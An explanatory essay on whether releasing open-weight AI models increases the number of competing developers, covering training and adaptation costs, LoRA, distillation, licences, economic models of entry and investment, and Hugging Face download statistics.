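# Open-weight AI models and the number of competing developers

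## What releasing a model's weights lets other people do

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight AI model, which are the numbers the model learns in training. Whoever has the weights can run the model on their own machines, change it and share the changed version. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have all released open-weight large language models (programs that produce text by predicting what comes next). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models closed, which means that the weights are private and customers use the models by sending text to the company's service and getting text back.

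Open-weight releases became much more common after February 2023, when Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers and the weights leaked. The best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by a matter of months. A common view is that free weights bring in many new developers, which intensifies competition and makes AI harder to keep safe. Others welcome the new developers and expect a safer outcome. Both views start from a claim about cost, which depends on what a download saves someone and what they still have to pay for.

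### How a model gets its weights

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer gathers a very large body of text, filters out duplicates and junk, and has the model predict each next token (a word or piece of a word), adjusting the weights after every batch to improve later predictions. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and many facts, but is not yet much use as an assistant. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining as taking weeks or months and using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

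Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples to change how the model behaves or what it is good at. The developer may show the model good answers to copy, or score its answers and train it to produce more like those that score well. Bengio and colleagues rate fine-tuning as moderately computing-intensive and very labour-intensive, since people have to write, label or check the examples, though machine-generated examples are replacing some of that labour.

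The cost of developing a model depends a good deal on which expenses are counted. One example is the pretraining of Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in July 2025. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that the model has 1 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for any one token, and was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens. A standard rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations per active weight per token, so the run needed about 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion operations, or 3 × 10²⁴. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that Chinese developers use chips that peak at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, reach 15 to 35% of that in pretraining, and rent for $1.50 to $3 an hour. On those assumptions, the pretraining run cost between $4 million and $17 million.

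Before the final training run, developers pay for small-scale experiments, data generation, and models they never release. Denain and Wu, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that the final training runs of its released models took less than 10% of it. The pattern was similar at two much smaller Chinese companies over roughly the following year. MiniMax spent $141 million, 23% of it on final runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, 12% of it on final runs.

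The leading developers now spend far more. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates of the cost of the most expensive single training run. That cost has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars. Total spending on computing, which covers more than training, has grown faster. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A data centre that draws a gigawatt typically costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

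A person who downloads a model's weights skips the pretraining run and all the work that led up to it, including the failed experiments. This saves a great deal, but only for someone who would otherwise have had to pretrain a model.

### Running and adapting a downloaded model

Running the model is the first cost that remains after its weights are released. At one byte per weight, Kimi K2 takes up about a terabyte of memory, so just loading it requires more than a dozen data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Small open-weight models fit on a laptop, but most people who use the big ones will rent hardware or pay a hosting company for each answer, much as they would pay the owner of a closed model.

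Adapting the model also costs money, but the amount can be small. Conventional fine-tuning adjusts every weight and produces a complete new copy of the model for each task. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced low-rank adaptation, describes this as prohibitively expensive for a model the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, and proposes training a small add-on instead.

Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Suppose one of them, *W*, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16,777,216 numbers. Low-rank adaptation freezes *W* and places two thin matrices beside it: *B*, with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A*, with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying *B* by *A* gives a full 4,096 by 4,096 table of adjustments. For an input *x*, the layer used to compute *Wx*, and it now computes

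*y* = *Wx* + *BAx*.

Training changes only the numbers in *B* and *A*. Each contains 4,096 × 8 numbers, for a total of 65,536, or about 0.4% of the original 16.8 million. For a matrix of *d* by *k* numbers and a rank of *r* (here 8), *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024) gives the general count as *r* × (*d* + *k*), compared with *d* × *k* for the full matrix.

The adjustments are limited in form, because every row of *BA* is a mixture of the same eight rows. This limit seems to matter less in practice than one might expect. *LoRA* reports quality equal to or better than full fine-tuning on the four models it tested, including GPT-3. Developers usually start *B* at zero, as *BaLoRA* (2026) explains, so that the add-on has no effect until training begins. When training ends, they add *BA* to *W*, and the adapted model takes no more compute to run than the original.

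For GPT-3, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000 but the memory needed by a factor of only 3. The frozen weights have to stay in memory while the small matrices train, so anyone adapting a very large model still needs powerful hardware, if only for a short time. They also need to find good training examples and know how to use them.

Some owners of closed models also sell fine-tuning. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) note in *Open-Access AI* that OpenAI offered it through its own service, but restricted what customers could train for and required their data to sit on OpenAI's servers. Releasing a model's weights therefore lowers the price of adapting it and also removes the owner's power to refuse.

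### Training a successor, and distillation

Nobel and colleagues say that outsiders cannot use released weights to build the next, better model, at least when the developer keeps the training data private. An outsider can adjust the existing model, but a larger model or one with a different internal design needs a new round of training, and nobody can recover the exact training data from the weights. Nobel and colleagues give the example of Llama 3, a great improvement on Llama 2 that no engineer outside Meta could have produced from Llama 2's weights.

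Without the training data, outsiders cannot rebuild a model, but they may still be able to compete with it, because they can continue pretraining the released weights on new text. Even with every document Meta used, a newcomer would have to pay for the computing. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) makes the same point about AI in general, that published code and knowledge do not give people the means to reproduce a highly capable model.

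Distillation gives a "student" model much of the skill of a stronger "teacher" model without repeating the work that went into the teacher. The developer puts a large number of questions to the teacher, records the answers, often with the reasoning written out, and fine-tunes the student to produce the same answers. Bengio and colleagues cite DeepSeek, which used the outputs of its reasoning model R1 to fine-tune other models, including DeepSeek-V3, reportedly for about $10,000 in V3's case. That figure excludes the cost of pretraining V3. Distillation improves a model that someone has already paid to make, so it suits a company that has its own base model or has downloaded one.

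Distillation also works on closed models, since it needs only the model's answers. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. With an open-weight teacher, a developer can generate as many answers as its hardware allows, and no owner can notice the activity and cut off access.

If followers can copy what works, they should need fewer experiments and use a larger share of their computing for final training runs. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in the three companies they studied. MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, which fits the pattern, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three uncertain data points too few to settle the question. Even a clear result would provide little evidence about released weights in particular, because followers also learn from publications, from rumour, and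 from seeing that something can be done.

### Open weights, open source and licences

Companies often call their open-weight models "open source", a term that in software means anyone may use, study, change and share the source code. Weights alone do not allow all of this. In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the software definition, published a definition for AI. It requires the weights, the code and information about the training data, on terms that let people use the system for any purpose. Some critics find even this too weak because it does not require the data itself. Paris and colleagues describe a wider dispute over "open-washing", or marketing models as open while keeping important parts private.

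Most of the famous releases fall short of the stricter standard. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who helped build the fully open OLMo models, classifies Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM as open-weight. He lists OLMo, Pythia, SmolLM and Marin, which come mostly from research groups, as open source. Nvidia's Nemotron is in between, since much of its data is published but not all.

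Licences then set limits on what people may do with the weights they have. DeepSeek's models and many of Alibaba's Qwen models carry standard permissive licences, under which anyone may modify and sell them. Other developers write their own terms, and Lambert's list for October 2026 shows what these can contain:

- Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open require a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model, above a threshold of $20 million. MiniMax M3 sets its threshold at $20 million a year.
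- Llama 4 requires products to display "Built with Llama", and derived models to carry the name.
- Llama, Muse and MiniMax M3 come with lists of forbidden uses. For the first three generations of Gemma, Google reserved a right to restrict use remotely, and it dropped its custom terms with Gemma 4.

Courts have tested few of these terms. The terms that affect competition are the money thresholds, because they exempt hobbyists and small firms and take effect when a company grows big enough to be a commercial rival. Nobel and colleagues criticise a similar clause in Llama 3.2's licence, which required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission to use the model.

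### Three kinds of developer

"Building AI" can mean several quite different activities, and a release does something different for each.

| Group | What they do | What they need | What released weights change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model makers | Pretrain their own base model | Thousands of chips, trillions of tokens, a research staff | Little in the bill for pretraining; they gain a model to study and distil |
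| Model adapters | Modify released weights, for example by fine-tuning | Good examples, some skill, modest computing | They can work without the owner's permission |
| Application builders | Build a product on a model without changing its weights | Software skills, customers, and a hosted model or their own hardware | They have another supplier to choose from |

One organisation can belong to more than one group. Moonshot AI is a model maker. The people who removed the safeguards from Llama to produce "badLlama", which Nobel and colleagues mention, are model adapters. A bank that uses an unmodified Llama to run its customer-service desk is an application builder, and it could have built much the same service on a closed model.

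Published figures tend not to separate these three groups. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines an "AI developer" as any organisation that "designs, builds, or adapts" models or systems, which includes all three. A count using this definition could double even if no new company pretrained a model.

### The argument in four steps

The worry about open weights and competition runs like this:

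1. Released weights remove a cost of building AI.
2. More people and organisations therefore build AI.
3. More builders mean more competition.
4. More builders make safety harder to secure.

Releasing a model's weights spares developers who adapt it the cost of pretraining a base model, which they could not otherwise afford. The saving is much smaller for application builders, who would not have pretrained a model anyway and were paying by use. Anyone who wants to train a new frontier model still needs to find the chips and the money.

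Lowering the cost of building brings in new people only if that cost was what kept them out. Some would-be builders lack customers or skill, which free weights don't provide. Others already build on closed models and would switch, which changes their supplier but not the total number of builders. Additional builders also don't always compete with the major AI companies. For example, ten thousand adaptations of Llama for legal or medical work may compete intensely with one another but very little with OpenAI.

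The safety step combines two fears. One is that rival developers will cut testing short to release first, which depends on there being more serious rivals. The other is that somebody will download a capable model, remove its safeguards and use it to do harm, which could happen even if only one company released weights and competition never changed.

Supporters of openness reject the safety step. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that open models are safer than closed ones, just as open-source software benefits from having many people inspect the code and find faults. Nobel and colleagues think the analogy partly holds. Outside researchers can probe an open model freely and publish what they find, whereas with a closed one they must trust the company. But without the training data they often cannot tell where a fault came from, and unlike programmers working on shared software,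 they have no reliable way to contribute a repair to the original. The same access also helps people who want to remove the model's safeguards.

Lambert records that people also want open models because they distrust concentrated power: "How can we trust one group to govern this technology safely?" This argument depends on new developers appearing and on what they build, whereas researchers can scrutinize a model without founding a company. If releases produce thousands of developers who adapt models or build applications but hardly any who make new base models, a handful of companies still decide which base models exist and on what terms, and openness has spread power less than its supporters hope. There would also be less reason to fear a more crowded race between model makers.

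## What economic theory predicts about entry

A company enters a market when it expects to earn more than entry will cost. Free weights encourage entry into what economists call the "downstream" market, where companies adapt base models or build products on them, but discourage entry "upstream", where companies make the base models. For a start-up that wants to sell a note-taking tool to doctors, a suitable free model lowers costs, so a business that would have lost money may now make some. A start-up that wants to train its own base model saves little on pretraining, and its future customers can now get a competing model for free. The number of companies adapting models or building applications can therefore rise while the number of model makers stays the same or falls.

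The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio 2025) is more cautious. It says that open-weight releases probably increase competition among application developers, but that they could either increase or decrease competition among model developers, and it lists the whole question as a key gap in the evidence. To support the downstream benefit, it cites an estimate that €1 billion invested in open-source software in the EU in 2018 produced €65–95 billion of economic impact, and suggests that open-weight AI might have a similar effect. However, that estimate doesn't measure how many firms entered or whether they built models or applications.

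In the second edition's chapter on open-weight models, Bengio and colleagues note that releases let developers with fewer resources replicate, study and build on existing systems, but they do not assess the effect on competition at either level. They had narrowed the report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped the 2025 chapter on market concentration, so the omission does not mean the question had been settled.

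### What a newcomer needs besides a model

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj predict in *Old Moats for New Models* that a few firms will dominate the upstream market even if knowledge of how to build models spreads. They draw on a 1986 paper by David Teece, who argued that who profits from an innovation depends on appropriability, meaning how well the innovator can keep its knowledge from others, and on control of complementary assets. These assets are the things a firm needs besides the innovation to sell it, such as factories, a sales network or a trusted brand. When the knowledge spreads but the complementary assets stay scarce, the profits go to whoever owns the assets. For example, patents on insulin formulations expired more than two decades ago, yet Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate that market because of their brands and distribution.

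For AI, Azoulay and colleagues name six complementary assets:

- Computing power for training. Meta planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, worth about $10 billion at retail prices. Publishing Llama's weights gave nobody else a share of those chips.
- The means to serve a model to large numbers of people, which includes distribution. Google and Microsoft can build their models into browsers that people already use, and Meta can do the same with WhatsApp.
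- Training data that is not public. If courts require licences for copyrighted text, only wealthy firms may be able to assemble enough of it.
- Feedback from users, which a developer can use to improve its next model. Azoulay and colleagues think it is too early to tell how strong this advantage will be.
- Safety and governance procedures. Strict safety rules could help the firms that already have such procedures in place.
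- Benchmarks, the tests by which the industry compares models.

A model maker needs nearly all of these assets, while an application builder can do without most of them.

Azoulay and colleagues treat the leak of Meta's LLaMA weights in March 2023 as a natural experiment. Within a month, outsiders had produced versions that followed instructions better or ran on smaller machines. By the end of 2023, 30% of the language models that start-ups and academic groups had introduced were built on Llama or two of its direct descendants, Alpaca and Vicuna. Customers kept adopting the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in large numbers. Both results fit the theory, but the experiment has no control group. ChatGPT had come out a few months before the leak, and excitement about it would have drawn in many developers anyway.

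If complementary assets keep the upstream market closed, free models have to come from a company that already owns those assets. Azoulay and colleagues therefore think that a thriving open AI sector may depend on a single "rogue" technology giant that releases its models to weaken other giants. Meta was the obvious candidate. Such a company could absorb outsiders' improvements, attract researchers who want to publish, and sell services on top of a model that has become standard.

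Even a company that kept releasing its models openly while its rivals did not would do little to increase the number of model makers. Azoulay and colleagues compare such a company to Google, whose release of the Android operating system brought in many phone manufacturers and app developers but hardly any new makers of operating systems. They add that a free model reduces the profits available to other model makers and so may push them towards building applications. They also warn that Meta could tighten its terms once openness no longer suited it. The $20 million threshold in the licence for Muse Spark Open is a move towards tighter terms.

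Evidence since 2024 fits the argument about computing power less well. *Kimi K3*, an article in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, ranked Moonshot AI third and Z.ai fifth among the leading developers in July 2026, ahead of Google DeepMind. Neither is a technology giant, and Lambert notes that the Chinese labs have raised orders of magnitude less capital than their American rivals. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, also finds less concentration among the makers of frontier models than among the cloud companies that supply them.

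Azoulay and colleagues acknowledged that cheaper training methods could erode the value of some assets, and that firms not yet founded might end up in control. They expected a small group of dominant firms in either case. This prediction is difficult to refute because it can hold even if the members of the group change, and it is weaker than the claim that today's leaders will stay dominant.

### Whether openness strengthens large firms

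David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue that openness can entrench large firms, not just leave them in place. In *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, Foster (2025) summarises their criticism that companies take from shared software and data, disclose too little about their own systems, and strengthen their position through open-washing.

Bengio argues that a release could have this effect because outside developers build their tools around the released model, which makes it an industry standard. The company then takes their improvements into its own products for free and recruits from a pool of people who already know its technology. Slater and Masiello (2023), in *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from 'Big Tech'?*, add that programmers can rewrite any part of an ordinary open-source program, whereas everyone who builds on LLaMA is stuck with decisions that Meta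 made in pretraining. If these critics are right, new downstream developers can be a source of the large firm's power, so a growing number of them is not evidence that its power is shrinking.

Advocates of openness reply that people learn by working with released models, and some go on to compete with the leaders. Foster, a critic of the large firms, partly agrees. Foster says even a partial release can transfer technology, cut costs and build skills, and expects intense competition for technological leadership to keep such releases coming. The investor Kai-Fu Lee argued in 2018 that openness and speed in AI research would shift influence in the field away from a small elite, and the later rise of Chinese developers supports this prediction.

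It is less clear how much of that rise came from released weights. One idea behind Kimi K3 is a new design for the part of a model that relates words to one another. Lambert traces this idea through papers that academics helped write in 2024. Moonshot could have read those papers even if no company had ever released a model's weights. The advocates' case also depends on teams that adapt models going on to build their own, which takes different skills. Fine-tuning teaches a team how to choose examples and test results, but not how to run thousands of chips for weeks without a failure.

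Slater and Masiello take a middle position and think the outcome depends on what customers want. More than 1,000 researchers trained the open model BLOOM over 117 days on a French public supercomputer, with a grant worth about €3 million. It could not match the best commercial systems. If most customers are content with a model that is good enough, organisations of that size can survive alongside the largest companies. But those customers are also the most likely to use a free model, so a small company that hopes to sell to them has the most to lose when one is released.

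### How a free model limits a rival's price

Jessica Taylor put the upstream prediction into a small mathematical model in the 2024 post *How do open AI models affect incentive to race*. One company sells a closed model that cost *x* to train, and the best free model cost *y*, which is less than *x*. Let *f*(*x*) be what a model with training cost *x* is worth to a customer per day. Since the customer can have the free model for nothing, the most they will pay for the closed one is the difference in value, *f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*). With *n* identical customers over *m* days, the company's revenue is

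*nm*(*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)).

A better free model means a larger *f*(*y*), and therefore less revenue.

These illustrative numbers are not Taylor's. Suppose a model that costs *x* to train is worth 20√*x* to all customers combined over its commercial life. If there is no free model, the company charges that full amount and makes a profit of 20√*x* − *x*. Profit is highest when the company spends 100, which brings in 200 and leaves a profit of 100. Spending 81 or 121 would leave 99.

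Once a free model exists, the company's profit is 20(√*x* − √*y*) − *x*. The free model reduces profit by 20√*y* no matter how much the company spends, so the best spend is still 100, which yields a profit of 100 − 20√*y*.

| Training cost of the free model (*y*) | Revenue of a company that spends 100 | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| No free model | 200 | 100 |
| 4 | 160 | 60 |
| 9 | 140 | 40 |
| 16 | 120 | 20 |
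| 25 | 100 | 0 |

The profit disappears at *y* = 25. That free model cost only a quarter as much to train as the closed one, but it is worth half as much to customers, because each extra unit of training spending adds less value than the one before. The company can now charge only 100, which just covers the cost of training its model. Customers, who used to pay the full 200, now keep half of it. Application builders are among those customers, so the release that drives out a model maker also leaves more money for businesses downstream.

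The free model has no effect on investment while *y* is below 25. The company spends 100 whether *y* is 4 or 24, but nothing if *y* is 26. Taylor finds something similar for a company that already has a model and is considering a better one. If its current model is worth 140 and the upgrade would be worth 200, the upgrade adds 60 to revenue, with or without a free model weaker than the current one. But if the company expects a free model worth 160, the upgrade will add only 40 once that model arrives, because the old model will earn nothing and the upgraded one will earn 40. Taylor concludes that better open models either reduce the incentive to race or leave it unchanged.

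This result depends on several assumptions. Customers must regard the free model as a weaker version of the same product. A closed model that is better at programming, for example, may keep its price among programmers. Taylor's analysis also ignores the cost of running the models. Customers of a large free model still pay somebody to host it, and a closed company can add that amount to its price. Finally, Taylor assumes a single closed company. Two companies with equally good models would undercut each other until the price approached zero, so there would be little profit left for a free model to reduce. Taylor defends this assumption by arguing that companies specialise, so each has something like a monopoly in its niche.

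The assumption that matters most for entry is that the free model does not help anyone train a better one. Taylor lists such help among the effects left out. Suppose, at the other extreme, that a developer could start from the free weights and pay only the difference, *x* − *y*. In the illustration, its profit would then be (10 − √*y*)². With *y* at 25, it would spend 75 instead of 100 and earn 25 instead of zero. Some companies that could never have raised 100 might raise 75, and the number of developers with models near the frontier could rise, at least until they competed the profit away. The actual effect is between the two cases, because distillation and continued pretraining save a developer only part of the cost of a new model.

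Readers of the post also questioned whether profit is the right motive to study. One suggested that a government that had given up on catching the leaders might change its mind once its researchers could learn from a released model, and that governments care much less than companies about lost revenue. Another observed that start-up founders are unusually confident of success, so the prospect of low profits may take a long time to deter them.

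### Dean Ball's claim about investment

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made a related argument on July 17, 2026, just after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" and wrote that they "deter further AI capex" (capital spending), as Dellinger (2026) reports in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*. According to cloudmagazin (2026), Ball distinguishes how quickly AI reaches users from how quickly the best models improve. On this view, open models do about as much as closed ones to spread AI, but they slow improvement because a company will not invest billions in a lead it will soon lose to a free model.

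Ball's employer would gain from less competition, but Lambert agrees with Ball despite having spent years building open models. In Lambert's account, closed labs earn lower margins and have less profit to put into the next model. Investors who expect lower margins also value the labs less, which makes it harder for the labs to raise money. Lambert still expects OpenAI and Anthropic to remain among the most valuable companies in the world. Unlike Ball, Lambert welcomes the slowdown because it gives society more time to prepare and puts less power in the hands of a few labs.

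*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) rejects Ball's argument. Stout cites Linux, a free operating system that copied much of what Windows and macOS did, and says investment moved to the businesses built on it, including Android and much of cloud computing. Stout also sees a contradiction in Ball's position. If customers still value frontier models, they will pay for them and free models pose little threat, but if customers stop paying, they have decided that frontier models are not worth the price.

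This does not follow. In the illustration, customers value the closed model's lead at 100 when *y* = 25, yet no company can profit from producing it. The Linux example also does not fully support Stout's argument, because a shift in investment from models to applications is compatible with Ball's claim that the frontier will advance more slowly.

Ball's argument differs from Taylor's in assuming that free models follow the leader, whereas Taylor's free model stays the same however much the company spends. Suppose there is no free model until halfway through the commercial life of the company's model, when one just as good appears. Revenue is then 10√*x* instead of 20√*x*, and the most profitable spend and the resulting profit both fall from 100 to 25. A free model that follows the leader can therefore cut investment by three quarters without driving the company out of business.

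How much this matters depends on how long a lead lasts. Lambert estimated in July 2026 that the lead had shrunk to something like three to five months, from six to nine. But leading developers replace their own models every few months, so even a lead that short may cover most of the time a model earns money. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that use of closed models and demand for computing both held up after DeepSeek's release in January 2025. This counts against a strong version of Ball's claim, although spending might have grown even faster without the free model.

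### Why companies release models anyway

In Taylor's economic model, whoever trains a free AI model earns nothing from it. Ball expects that the state would end up paying for AI in a world of open models. Stout answers that private companies have supplied free software for decades, usually because they were selling something else.

Two products are complements if people use them together, so that a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. A company that sells one gains when the other becomes cheap. Nvidia sells the chips on which models run, and Alibaba rents out computing through its cloud business. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, attributes the Nvidia chief executive's support for open models to commercial motives. Meta sells advertising, and better AI can make its apps more attractive whether or not anyone pays for the model. Participants in the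 forum discussion *How to model the future of open source LLMs* explain Llama 3 this way, and one of them notes that the strategy has no natural spending limit. If the complement earns enough, a company can justify giving away a model that cost billions.

Companies without a large business of this kind may release models because they are behind. Ball says of the Chinese labs that "very few people would pay for sub-frontier models from China". Lambert offers a similar but friendlier explanation, that the labs needed adoption, attention and feedback, especially from developers in the San Francisco Bay Area. Moonshot had another reason, a shortage of computing power. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3. Releasing the weights would let other companies serve the customers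 it could not. The licence requires the larger hosts to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, so the company could still earn some income from them.

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, try to measure what a release is worth to the company that makes it. They use data from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and a two-stage economic model in which owners choose how open to be and downstream developers then choose which AI model to build on. By their estimate, the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They attribute the rest to later gains, as the owner improves its next model by learning from what developers do with the current one.

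Jamison and Yu infer those later gains rather than observe them. They assume that owners choose the most profitable level of openness, and calculate how large the future benefit must be to justify the observed choices. Sales of chips or cloud services, or misjudgement by the owners, could account for some of the difference.

The two kinds of motive affect the number of model makers differently. Companies that release models to sell a complement are mostly giants already, as Azoulay and colleagues expected, and their releases make it harder for companies whose business is selling models. A company that is catching up can use a release to enter the market, because it attracts users whom a little-known lab could not otherwise reach. That motive may fade with success, since Habibi (2025), cited by Jamison and Yu, finds that the incentive to release weakens as a model's quality approaches the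 frontier. Moonshot's promise to release Kimi K3 is a counterexample, at least for now. A company that stops releasing models cannot withdraw the weights it has already published, but those models lose value as better ones appear. The pressure on rivals' prices therefore lasts only while someone keeps paying to train new free models.

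## The estimate of tens of thousands of new coders and the repository counts

The idea that free weights would attract many new developers spread in the spring of 2023, after the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked. Schneier and Waldo (2023), in *Big Tech Isn't Prepared for A.I.'s Next Chapter*, wrote at the end of May that someone with a mid-priced laptop could now customise an existing model in a few hours, while training a new one had taken tens of thousands of machines and millions of dollars. They listed Alpaca, Dolly, StableLM and others, all released in the previous few months, and noted that most were based on LLaMA.

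A Google engineer had reached a similar conclusion in an internal memo, which leaked a few weeks before the essay appeared. The memo argued that closed AI development had no "moat", meaning a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out. Osborne, Ding and Kirk (2024), in *The AI Community Building the Future?*, quote the memo's prediction that "open source solutions will out-compete companies like Google or OpenAI".

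More than three years later, this has not happened. Hugging Face reviewed the field on November 30, 2026, in Reynolds's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026). *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (凤凰网, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site iFeng, gives the review's main figures. The leading open models matched the best closed models' scores two to five months later. On one software-engineering test, the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks, and the leading model solved 74%. On a test of scientific work, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

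The open models that come close were made by companies that pretrain their own models, such as Z.ai and Moonshot AI, rather than by people with laptops. Schneier and Waldo had partly anticipated this. They thought open-source communities were not very good at original innovation but could be overwhelming once they had something to copy and improve.

Schneier and Waldo argued that governments could no longer control AI by dictating what research people did, because there were "too many researchers doing too many different things in too many different countries". In their view, governments could regulate how people used AI, which would restrain only those who obey the law, or they could offer rewards for useful work.

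This argument holds even without a very large number of developers, since a few hundred people scattered across forty countries would be hard to supervise. It applies much better to people who modify released weights than to organisations that pretrain models, because a government can trace the chips and money that pretraining takes. The number of developers matters more for competition, and so does what they produce.

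### What "tens of thousands" could mean

Some people put the influx at "tens of thousands" of new coders. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it doesn't specify what someone has to do to be counted. Many people download a model, try it once and forget about it. Some fine-tune it, and some of those publish the result. Fewer are still publishing a year later, and very few build something that takes customers from an established company. The number of people who download models could be far higher than tens of thousands, and the number who compete with OpenAI could be far lower.

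Meta has used "tens of thousands" to describe both start-ups and models. In September 2023 it reported that tens of thousands of start-ups were using its latest Llama model. A start-up can use Llama without changing it, so many of them are presumably application builders. At the 2025 LlamaCon conference, Meta's Chris Cox said that thousands of developers were making tens of thousands of derivative models, according to AEI's *Agents, Access, and Advantage* (2025).

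A Hugging Face report from the summer of 2026, quoted by Constellation Research, supports Cox's figure for models. It counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, 4.7 times as many as from Llama, which implies about 32,000 Llama derivatives. Mark Zuckerberg told the same conference that people had downloaded Llama 1.2 billion times. If both figures are roughly right, there have been nearly 40,000 downloads for every published derivative.

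Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, gave a much larger estimate in a 2026 interview with the newsletter writer Ksenia, published as *Hugging Face's Clem Delangue*. He thought that "maybe a few hundred thousand" people, or the low millions, had the skills to train, fine-tune and optimise models, though the interview's introduction gives the figure as "a few million". He expects the number to reach 50 or 100 million as coding agents take over the difficult parts. The estimate includes people who could build AI but don't, and Delangue's company benefits from having more people who can.

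Joint work on a single base model involves far fewer people. Osborne and colleagues describe BLOOM, the open model trained on a French supercomputer, as the largest "open source" AI collaboration until then. It had over 1,000 volunteers from more than 250 institutions in more than 70 countries.

### How many models exist and how many get used

Hugging Face stores everything in repositories, folders that hold a model, a dataset or a "Space" (a small web app that demonstrates a model). The site had more than 300,000 model repositories in August 2023, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). It now has more than 3 million. Anyone with an account can add one, so the tenfold increase measures uploads, and most uploads have hardly any users.

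Osborne and colleagues made one of the first large studies of the site, when it held 348,181 models. More than 70% of the models had no downloads, while 1% accounted for 99% of all downloads. They also mapped which developers had contributed code to the same models. Of the around 100,000 developers covered, 89% had not worked on a model with anyone else, which leaves about 11,000 who had. Across 156,642 Spaces, the widely used models came from a handful of companies.

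Developers normally work alone on this kind of project. Osborne and colleagues cite earlier research that found an average of 1.18 developers per model and a median of one. A person who fine-tunes Llama on legal documents needs the weights but doesn't need to talk to Meta's engineers or to others adapting the model. In ordinary open-source software, too, a few projects often attract most of the work.

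Later studies found many more models but the same concentration. The largest, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), uses Hugging Face's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025. The summer 2026 figures below come from Hugging Face's own report, via theCUBE Research.

| Source | Public models | Models with few or no downloads | Concentration of downloads |
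|---|---|---|---|
| Osborne and colleagues | 348,181 | Over 70% had none | 1% of models took 99% |
| Longpre and colleagues, August 2025 | 1.88 million | 55% had fewer than 200 | 2,875 models took 49.6% |
| theCUBE Research, summer 2026 | 2.96 million | 85.6% had fewer than 200 | 1.5% of models took 99.2% |

The 55% and 85.6% figures for the share of little-used models must measure different things. In August 2025, about 1.03 million models had fewer than 200 downloads, and the site added 1.08 million models over the following year. Even if none of the new models had reached 200 downloads, the share would have risen from 55% to only 71%. Longpre and colleagues also counted at most one download per user per day, a stricter rule that should leave more models below the threshold, not fewer.

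The company's spring report, Hugging Face (2026), agrees more closely with Longpre and colleagues, and says about half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads. But it also attributes 49.6% of downloads to the 200 most popular models. This looks like a misreading of Longpre and colleagues, who took the top 200 models for each of 265 weeks. That gave them 2,875 different models, which together accounted for the 49.6%.

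Downloads are a poor measure of use because software makes many of them automatically. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running models, whose routine tests keep downloading a small model that hardly anyone uses. A Chinese account of the summer report, 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, reports that all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns text into numbers for purposes such as search, had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026 but only 5,156 likes in total. None of the 25 most downloaded models came out in 2026, and 13 of them dated from 2022.

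According to the same account, little of this activity involves anything like a frontier model. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion weights accounted for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion accounted for 1%. A developer who builds a search tool on all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is building AI in some sense, but is not competing with Anthropic.

### What adapters produce

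A count of derivative models suggests that thousands of people are each developing a base model in a new direction. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to study these derivatives. People who upload a modified model can tag it with the name of its parent, and Laufer and colleagues used these tags to draw family trees of models.

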